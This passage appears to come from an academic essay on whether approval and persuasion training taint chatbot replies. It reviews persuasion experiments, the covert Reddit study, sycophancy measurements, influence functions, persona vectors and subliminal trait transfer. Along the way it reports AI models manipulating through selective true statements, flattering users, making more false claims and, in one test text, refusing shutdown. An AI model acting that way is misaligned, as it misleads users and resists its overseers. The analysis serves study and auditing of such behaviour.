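The effects confined to certain users or topics are harder to reconcile with the inheritance view. A model acting as a therapist gave bad advice to susceptible users and good advice to everyone else, and people accepted wrong answers more readily when the scorer could not check them. Some of these experiments used simulated people and others had flawed set-ups, so their percentages are a poor guide to how commercial chatbots behave. But they establish that the same training can affect two replies from one model very differently, so the fact that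 a model was trained on approval is not enough to show that a particular reply is tainted.

If a model has learned to pursue the reward, even its good replies could be shaped by that pursuit. Suppose a chatbot answers 408 to 17 × 24 only because it expects a grader to check, and would answer 418 if it believed the grader preferred 418. The usual defence, that training merely preserved a correct answer, would no longer explain why the model gives it. On Klenk's indifference view, the answer begins to look like the politician's sound arguments, though Pepp and colleagues could still call it innocent. If such a model chose its words by predicting a person's approval, the generation-time view would have to treat its single draft as suspect, like the reply of the reasoning model that compared two openings.

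## Experiments that compare training with selection

Researchers have come closest to testing selection and training side by side in work on political persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with UK adults. The three studies included 42,357 different people, or 76,977 participants if each person is counted once for every study they joined.

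Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for between two and ten turns, and rated the position again. A control group talked about something nonpolitical, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. The researchers instructed every persuading model to persuade the participant and not to reveal that aim. Even the versions without the added training or selection were therefore under instructions to persuade, so the experiments can show only what training and selection add to the effect of those instructions.

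### Imitating what worked, or choosing what might

The second study tested a form of route D and a form of route B on two open models, the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Both had learned to hold a conversation by imitating 100,000 general dialogues. The models without either treatment resemble route A, except that they were instructed to persuade.

For route D, the researchers took conversations from the first study and predicted each participant's final view from their starting view, the issue and personal details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final view exceeded this prediction by the most, and trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of them. For route B, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. Each time the participant wrote, the Llama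 model drafted 12 replies and the trained GPT-4o picked the one to send. Other participants talked to a model with both treatments or neither.

| Persuasive effect, in points | Neither | Fine-tuning | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, selection added 2.32 points and fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be chance. Selection worked about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the untreated ones.

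Choosing among drafts for a particular listener changed what people believed, while training on successful persuasion barely did. This supports the generation-time view less strongly than it first appears to, because the comparison was uneven. The scorer was a much stronger model than the smaller Llama, had learned from six times as many conversations as the fine-tuned models, and intervened at every turn.

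Chance may also explain much of the gap. Each conversation in the first study had only one listener, and some listeners change their minds more easily than others. Judging by the published standard errors, people's final views scattered by roughly 16 points around what their starting views predicted. If differences between the conversations themselves have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best quarter would have exceeded the prediction by about 20 points on average, but with new listeners those conversations would be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than the average of the whole pool. A scorer that learns from all the conversations can average out some of the chance variation between listeners.

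This affects the inheritance view, which argues from the premise that training strengthened certain dispositions because they had moved people. If most of the chosen conversations succeeded because of who was listening, the fine-tuning mainly strengthened habits that had little to do with the success. The researchers wanted persuasion throughout, but the persuasive power of the copied habits would explain rather little of what the model now writes.

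The study did not include a version of route C, such as using the scorer to train the Llama models by reinforcement learning and then sending single drafts. Given the mathematics of best-of-*n*, such training might have come close to selection. Without that comparison, the experiment compares two uses of related data, and nobody can tell how much of the result is due to when the choosing happened.

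### More claims, and fewer true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made. A language model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Selection lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.89.

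The rise may have little to do with persuasion. Before choosing the winning conversations, the researchers excluded all conversations with the six least persuasive models, all fairly small. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones made more accurate claims. The fine-tuned Llamas were therefore trained to imitate more accurate models as well as more persuasive conversations.

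On the inheritance view, the additional accuracy is tainted, just as a correct sum is, while on the feature-by-feature view it passes.

The false claims that came with selection don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. In a separate arm, the researchers told the larger Llama to make up evidence whenever this would work better than the truth. Compared with an instruction to argue from real facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, but persuasion was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Conditions with more false claims also didn't persuade better once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look like a by-product of something else the scorer rated highly. If so, they don't meet Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation, although they still misinform the participant.

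The scorer selected partly for information. Selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and participants said they had learned more. Across the eight persuasion strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the scorer probably also selected for other persuasive features.

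A simple instruction increased persuasiveness as much as the search did. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could, with no scorer or training. Defenders of the generation-time view must explain why comparing drafts taints a message when an instruction with the same effect does not. They could count instructions as a possible cause of taint too, but then their view would no longer be about selection among candidates. The system-level view avoids this problem because the instruction and the scorer are both parts of a system that somebody set up.

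Pepp and colleagues could call the fact-based arguments innocent. On Klenk's indifference view, however, a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned resembles the vote-seeking politician. Klenk's criticism applies to every experimental arm, so the differences between arms cannot be evidence for it.

### Stronger models gain less from selection

The third study used closed models that their developers had already trained extensively. Here the scorer chose from 20 drafts at each turn.

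| Persuasive effect, in points | One draft | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The average gain was 0.80 points, about a third of the gain for the Llama models. In the second study, selection from 12 drafts did not help closed models. In both studies, any loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

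Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. If the scores of a model's drafts follow a bell curve, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the expected gain in score by only 15%, while halving the spread of the scores halves the gain. Anything that makes a model's replies more alike, including earlier training, whether or not it was for persuasion, would reduce the gain from selection.

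Selection added only 0.27 points to the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is awkward for the generation-time view, which holds that comparison among drafts is what matters. Each of that model's replies was chosen from 20 drafts, so on this view it is as open to suspicion as a reply from the small Llama. A defender can reply that taint depends on why a message was sent, not on how much difference the selection made. But if the 20 drafts are nearly the same, the choice among them explains little of what the user reads.

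The studies also cover the case that most strongly supported this view, in which the scorer knows something about the listener. For about half the participants, the system received details such as their age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion. With the Llama models, these details added 0.89 points under selection alone and 0.94 under selection with fine-tuning. Without selection, they added 0.25 to the untreated models and 0.02 to the fine-tuned ones, both within the range of chance. We would expect this pattern if scorers are good at targeting. But in the third study, the details added more to single drafts (0.77 points) than to selected ones (0.35). Targeted selection may still be worse than a general habit of persuasion, but these experiments do not show that personal information reliably adds more to selected drafts than to single ones.

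### Two versions of GPT-4o

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people better with one draft than the August 2024 version did with the best of 20. The newer version was ahead by 3.50 points over all the conversations in the third study, and by 3.15 points when neither version used selection. Its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale, so they attribute the gap to the training OpenAI did after pretraining. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add only 1.59 points. A change in ordinary commercial training therefore increased persuasion more than would be expected from either a much larger model or an explicit search for persuasive replies.

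The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025, four weeks before the flattering update, so that update's new thumbs-up reward should not be the explanation. One clue is that, when told to argue from facts, the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which only 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under other instructions. Perhaps OpenAI had rewarded detailed answers for some unrelated reason, which made the model more persuasive as a side effect, or perhaps raters had preferred answers that convinced them.

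These two stories have different consequences for causal-history views. In the first, the newer model's effect on people is a by-product, because it does not explain why the model's habits spread. In the second, the effect does explain the spread, so on the feature-by-feature view the persuasive density of the replies would be at least partly tainted. The gap of 3.50 points is compatible with both stories, so it supports the inheritance view less than its size suggests.

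The result counts more clearly against using the generation-time view as a practical guide. An inspector who looked only for scorers running during conversations would have flagged the older version, which wrote 20 drafts, and passed the newer one, which wrote a single draft, even though the newer version was more persuasive and less accurate. On the system-level view, the inspector should test both versions as users encounter them, and would have found the problem without knowing its cause.

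### Sixteen drafts on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on people who, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, had not agreed to join a study. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies to 1,061 opinions. More than half of those opinions later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 for the analysis.

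A language model selected each reply from 16 drafts in a knockout tournament. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, the drafts came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which received only the post. In the personalised arm, the same models also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third arm, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on earlier comments that had won deltas and used it to write all the drafts.

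The generic replies earned deltas 17% of the time and the personalised ones 18%. The fine-tuned model's replies earned them 9% of the time, three times the rate for people's direct replies to posts.

The design cannot establish that training on successful messages failed again. No arm sent an unselected draft, so the tournament's effect cannot be measured in any of them. The arms also used different models. The fine-tuned arm had no drafts from Claude or Llama, which may have written the best entries in many tournaments. Fine-tuning may also have made its messages less persuasive, since it taught a strong model to write more like the forum's human members, whose direct replies rarely changed anyone's mind. With so few posts, the rates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, 12% to 23% for the generic arm and 5% to 14% for the fine-tuned arm, overlap slightly.

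The researchers told the forum about the experiment only afterwards, and many people objected that its members had never consented. That complaint applies equally to all three arms. The posters believed they were arguing with a person, and they would have been deceived even if a model with no special training had written only one draft of each reply. On the system-level view, this is easy to explain, because the fault is in what the researchers decided to do to the forum. Someone who holds a causal-history view can agree, but has to treat the deception as a separate wrong from any taint in the replies.

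Unlike this experiment, an older one included users who received unselected replies. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot companions, compared them with users who received replies chosen for predicted engagement. The users who received the chosen replies had longer conversations and returned more often. But Chai did not test a model trained on the same signal, so its experiment shows that selection for engagement can work on live users, but not whether training would have worked as well.

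### Training on measured changes of mind

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, separated two kinds of training that are easily confused. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it had otherwise refused to write persuasively on request. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with supporting arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where the preferred argument had shifted readers' ratings by clearly more than the other.

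They then recruited 835 Americans, each of whom read texts on ten political questions from one source: the model after one of the three stages, GPT-4, or a set of neutral texts. Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, a difference well within what chance could produce.

These results are surprising on a causal-history view, because most of the model's gain in persuasiveness came from imitating attempts to persuade by people and machines, as route A's model might have done in pretraining. Dalmiere and colleagues describe no filter for success at the fine-tuning stage, so the model imitated arguments whether or not they had worked. Only the last stage used a measured change in belief, and it added almost nothing. On the feature-by-feature view, that stage would taint the persuasive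 manner of the final texts only slightly, since nearly all of it was already there.

The experiment behind that conclusion has several weaknesses. The published averages are compatible with a true gain from preference optimisation of up to about 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gain from fine-tuning. Both training stages drew on the same collection of arguments, so the first may have left little for the second to learn from it. The researchers did not register their plan in advance. Oddly, GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts, even though it had instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. The study also compared one kind of training with another and had no selection arm, so it cannot show whether choosing among drafts would have had a larger effect.

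The earlier finding that imitating successful dialogues added little to the Llama models does not conflict with this one. Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations to train models that already argued readily, while Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites and had more to learn about arguing.

Reinforcement learning may gain more from a persuasion signal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote arguments to another language model and was rewarded for how far the listener moved towards the desired position. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of listeners. This is route C with a persuasion signal, the arm that the other studies lack. But the listeners were all machines.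 Forty-five people reviewed 149 transcripts and mostly found the simulated changes of mind reasonable, which does not show that people would have changed their own minds.

### Persuasion without a false sentence

Cheng and You's experiment is based on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics which shows that accurate messages can still be selected for their effect. In this theory, a sender decides in advance what to reveal in which circumstances. The receiver knows this policy and draws the correct conclusions, but the sender can still gain by revealing only part of the truth.

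Suppose that 30% of the people who ask a chatbot about opening a café have a sound plan, and that each will resign only if the chance that their plan is sound is at least 50%. With no advice, nobody resigns. If the chatbot encourages only the users whose plans are sound, 30% resign. If it also encourages three in seven of the others, 60% of users receive encouragement. Half of these users have sound plans, so all 60% resign. The chatbot can encourage someone with a poor plan by mentioning only the true points in the plan's favour.

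A developer who rewarded resignations in training would push a model towards that policy, and could get the same policy by using a scorer to choose among drafts. In both cases, a fact-checker would find every reply accurate. Yet half of the people who resigned had poor plans, and would presumably have stayed if they had known everything the chatbot knew. By Tarsney's test, the encouragement they received is manipulative. On the feature-by-feature view, the omissions are tainted, because a signal that rewarded understanding would have removed them. None of the experiments on people measured omissions of this kind, so the fine-tuned models may still have slanted the truth, even though fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.89 points.

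The size of the persuasive effect is not a good measure of taint either. A model can have a large effect innocently, by telling a participant something true and important that changes their mind. And on a causal-history view, a reply chosen from 20 drafts for its predicted effect on the reader may be defective even if it fails to persuade them. Someone who holds such a view can therefore accept every figure in these studies without changing their mind about taint. The figures matter more to a system-level theorist, who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users.

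## Whether training's part in one message can be measured

A user who is told that their café plan is brave may want to know whether approval training caused the praise. The feature-by-feature view requires an answer, because it makes a feature's taint depend on how much of that feature the effect signal explains. The persuasion experiments don't provide one, because they measured how much a model influences people.

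### How many users read flattery because of training

In the flattery example, training raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 81.5%. Out of 1,000 users, 815 now read flattery, where 100 would have read it from the base model. With the base model standing in for a model trained on a better signal, the formula for the degree of taint attributes 715 of the 815 flattering replies, or about 88%, to training:

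1 − 0.1 / 0.815 ≈ 0.88

Statisticians call the result the probability of necessity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that it did occur with the cause. It has applications in epidemiology and law, where one might ask whether a chemical caused a particular worker's illness. The 88% is then the chance that the flattery a given user received depended on training.

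The other 185 users get plain replies in spite of the training, as they would have from the base model.

The calculation assumes that only the training differs between the two figures, a condition called no confounding. A developer can meet it by sending the same prompts to both models.

It also assumes monotonicity, which here means that training never turned a flattering reply into a plain one. Suppose it did for 50 of the 100 users the base model would have flattered. Training would then account for 765 of the 815 flattering replies, or 94%, and for 50 of the 185 plain ones. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that without monotonicity the usual figure of 88% is still a valid lower bound. The true figure could be anywhere from 88% to 100%.

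An average can also be misleading for an individual user. Suppose one user in ten writes proudly about a success. The base model flatters 55% of these users and 5% of the others, while the trained model flatters 95% and 80%. The overall shares are still 10% and 81.5%, but the probability of necessity is 94% for the other users and only 42% for the proud ones, so a proud user who received flattery would more likely than not have received it without the training.

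### What the base model would have written this time

Monotonicity is a claim about individual occasions, and a language model chooses its words partly at random. Checking monotonicity therefore requires knowing what the base model would have written to the same user with the same random draws. The base and trained models' probabilities are not enough to determine this because, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, two systems can behave identically in every experiment and still differ in what would have happened on a particular occasion.

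They fill the gap by specifying how the random choice works. The program adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. One can then keep the random numbers, change the model and see what the changed model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced a finished text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, instead store the state of the random-number generator as the model writes, which takes almost no extra computation.

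With this sampler, a change in the model's probabilities can replace the chosen token only with one whose probability has risen relative to it. This guarantees monotonicity for a single choice between praise and plainness, but not for a whole reply, because the two models are continuing different texts after the first word that differs.

Other samplers are equally correct but give different answers. Suppose the base model opens with a question 80% of the time, praise 10% and a direct answer 10%, while the trained model never opens with a question, but opens with praise 81.5% of the time and a direct answer 18.5%. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the options in the order question, praise, direct answer. The base model then praises if the number is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the trained model if it is below 0.815. Both praise only if it is between 0.8 and 0.815, so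 training accounts for 98% of the trained model's praise. With the Gumbel sampler and the same probabilities, it accounts for 88%.

Whether training caused a particular user to receive flattery can therefore depend on code that doesn't change what any user is likely to read. It is hard to believe that a moral defect in the message also depends on that code. A defender of the feature-by-feature view would do better to base the verdict on how often a feature appears across many replies, and to accept a range for training's part in any single reply.

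### Which model counts as the base?

The 10% in the example is invented. In a real model, the figure depends on which earlier stage of training one compares the model with. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each, for nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training.

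On a test of whether advice protects the user's self-image, the open model OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after pretraining, 83.9% after fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training. The formula attributes 40% of the final sycophancy to later training if the pretrained model is the baseline, and 5% to preference training if the fine-tuned model is the baseline. The second comparison fits a question about approval better, because fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate answers. But developers often take those answers from existing chatbots. If approval training had shaped those chatbots, the fine-tuned model would already carry some of its influence, and 5% would be too low.

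The choice of test matters as much. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also studied OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model could answer, objected to its correct answers with short remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it abandoned them. The rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning to 32% after preference training, an attribution of 63%. Yang and colleagues also measured how often the model abandoned correct answers, but they used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Their rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, an attribution of 5%. Perhaps the forceful rebuttals changed the fine-tuned model's answers so often that preference training could add little.

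Even the 63% is not attributable to human approval. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers labelled a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without any judgement of the individual replies. A language model judged most of the other pairs. Blank and colleagues found that the pairs from the two Qwen models produced most of the increase. On Pepp and colleagues' condition, sycophancy learned this way is a by-product, unless Qwen3-32B had itself become sycophantic by pleasing people.

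### Comparing the models word by word

A developer with both the base model and the trained model can look for training's influence inside one reply. At each position, the developer gives the base model the trained model's reply so far and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next word. Multiplying the ratios of those probabilities gives the ratio for the whole reply. In the ideal flattery example, training makes every flattering reply 8.15 times as likely, and that entire increase may occur at one early word.

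Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison of this kind in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by a small Llama 2 chat model were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. The tokens that shifted were mostly matters of style, such as those that begin "Thank you" or "Great question", or that introduce a warning or refusal. Facts about a dog breed were almost unchanged. This resembles the feature-by-feature verdict on the café reply, in which the praise is suspect but what it says about the lease is not. However, two other chat models, trained only by imitation, showed similar shifts, so a shift in style alone doesn't show that a model was trained on approval.

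More recent measurements cover models with heavy reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with versions rewarded for correct answers. Under one training method, the trained model's probabilities were almost identical to the original's at more than 98% of positions. Under a less restrained method, they were almost identical at more than 83%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at far more positions.

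The few changed positions greatly affected accuracy. On a mathematics competition, the base model got about 8% of answers right and the more restrained trained version about 25%. When the team let the trained model choose about 38 tokens in each of the base model's answers, fewer than 4% of the total, the base model also reached 25%. Letting the base model choose about 29 tokens in the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to 8%. Most of the substituted words looked reasonable to a reader.

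These models were learning to solve problems, so the percentages don't carry over to approval training. But they do show that if training changed 5% of a message's words, it doesn't follow that training explains 5% of the message. Once the café reply begins "What a brave", even the base model will probably continue with "plan". A word count would class most of the compliment as unchanged, although the user would not have read any of it without the first word.

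The opposite mistake is possible too. If training makes each word of a 300-word reply just 2% more likely, it makes that exact reply about 380 times as likely. The probability of necessity for the exact wording is then 99.7%, and it would be the same for a dull explanation of a sum as for a compliment. Getting a useful figure requires grouping replies by a feature, such as whether they contain praise, and comparing the groups.

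Training's part in an omission is even harder to measure, because there is no word to compare. If the café reply leaves out the user's inexperience, the closest thing to a trace of training is a higher probability of ending the list after two risks.

### Tracing a reply back to particular ratings

Word-level comparison shows where training changed a reply but not which training data changed it. Influence functions are meant to answer that. They estimate how some quantity *f*, such as the probability of the praise, would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more:

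influence of *z* on *f* ≈ −(gradient of *f*) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on *z*)

A gradient measures how a quantity responds to small changes in each of the model's parameters. The loss on *z* measures how badly the model fits that example, and the matrix H describes how the total loss curves as the parameters change. The formula estimates which way the example pushes the parameters, how far they move given the rest of the data, and how that movement changes the praise.

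Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test texts was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. For a much smaller model, the top passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing".

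Those calculations covered only pretraining, so they could not attribute anything to a rating. The estimates also hold only for small changes around the finished model, and removing all approval training would be a large change. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that it performed poorly in most settings. Their most basic explanation is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing.

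The influence of ratings is easier to trace as far as the reward model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed about 4% of 15,000 human comparisons so that they favoured sycophantic replies. Influence functions picked out the reversed comparisons better than GPT-4o did. In the original data, human checkers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. A developer could use this method to find ratings that reward flattery. It would still not trace their influence from the reward model to the café reply, because reinforcement learning produces a great many intermediate drafts between the two.

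Tracing behaviour to those drafts has had little success so far. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving extra reward to drafts that did so, which meant the true cause of the habit was known. In two of three training runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone worked as well as the best method that targeted the habit. Attempts to identify individual drafts gave inconsistent results across runs. Retraining without the rewarded drafts worked better. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, it lowered the habit's rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random drafts had no effect.

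Sometimes there may be no particular ratings that explain a behavior. Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, choosing those that another attribution method marked as most responsible for sycophancy, and the sycophancy did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of the kind built from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. No single pair was necessary, though together they made the difference. This is a problem for attempts to attribute sycophancy to particular ratings, but less of one for the feature-by-feature view, which compares one whole signal with another.

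### Directions inside the model

Another approach is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find the one for sycophancy, researchers prompt a model to be sycophantic, then prompt it to be the opposite, and subtract the second set of average activations from the first. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes makes it more sycophantic. Researchers can also measure how far a reply or a round of training moves the model in that direction.

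If the café reply scores high on the sycophancy direction, approval training may not be the cause. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that the direction forms within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and that vectors from that stage still steered the finished chatbot. A model thus learns what sycophancy is by imitating text, long before anyone rates its replies, so the presence of the direction is no evidence of an effect signal.

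A change during training would be better evidence, though it can be hard to interpret. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo 3 towards sycophancy had less effect after preference training than before, while Blank and colleagues found that the model gave way to users more after that training. There may also be several directions to track. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites an argument by Vennemeyer and colleagues that sycophancy consists of separable components, each with its own direction. Praise for the café plan and agreement that it will succeed could then have developed differently during training.

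Researchers can also search for changes without naming a trait in advance. A tool called a crosscoder learns a single dictionary of concepts for the base model and the trained model, with one direction per model for each concept. If a concept has a direction only in the trained model, training may have added it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that the tool can wrongly mark a concept as new when the base model represents it as a combination of other concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a later version that found the relevant change in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models studied.

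An auditor could use such a tool to discover that a chatbot had developed a habit of reassuring people. But they would still need training records to know whether people's reactions had rewarded the habit, because imitating reassuring letters could produce the same internal change.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Someone without access to either model may be unable to find traces of the history in the text itself. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), gives an extreme example. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which re-examines the effect. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a related model without the instruction, on the remaining lists,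 and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than before.

Nobody could find any reference to cats in the lists, and a teacher with no interest in cats could have written any one of them. Yet the instruction must have affected the numbers, or the student could not have picked up the preference. A trait can influence a text without leaving anything in it that resembles the trait. So an auditor who finds no flattery in the café reply's sentence about the lease cannot conclude that a disposition to flatter played no part in producing it. Comparing many lists from both teachers might reveal a statistical difference, but that requires access to the other teacher as well as the text.

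The case also shows how an effect signal could influence a model that was never directly trained on one. If the teacher had learned to flatter from users' ratings, and a student picked up the habit from the teacher's numbers, approval would partly explain the student's flattery even though the student's fine-tuning data contained no ratings or compliments.

The effect looks fragile in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on a shortcut called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model that had learned a preference for wolves named them in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. Before training, it named them in 9%. One genuine case is enough for the argument about reading texts, but these results give little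 reason to think that chatbots commonly acquire flattery from lists of numbers.

Blank and colleagues' result is closer to ordinary practice, and it involved teacher models and a student model from different developers. Only 11 of OLMo 3's preference pairs included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving way. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. A careful reader would have expected such data to make the model less sycophantic. After training on the pairs from the two Qwen models, OLMo 3 gave way to users 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies and retrained it, it gave way 0.6% of the time.
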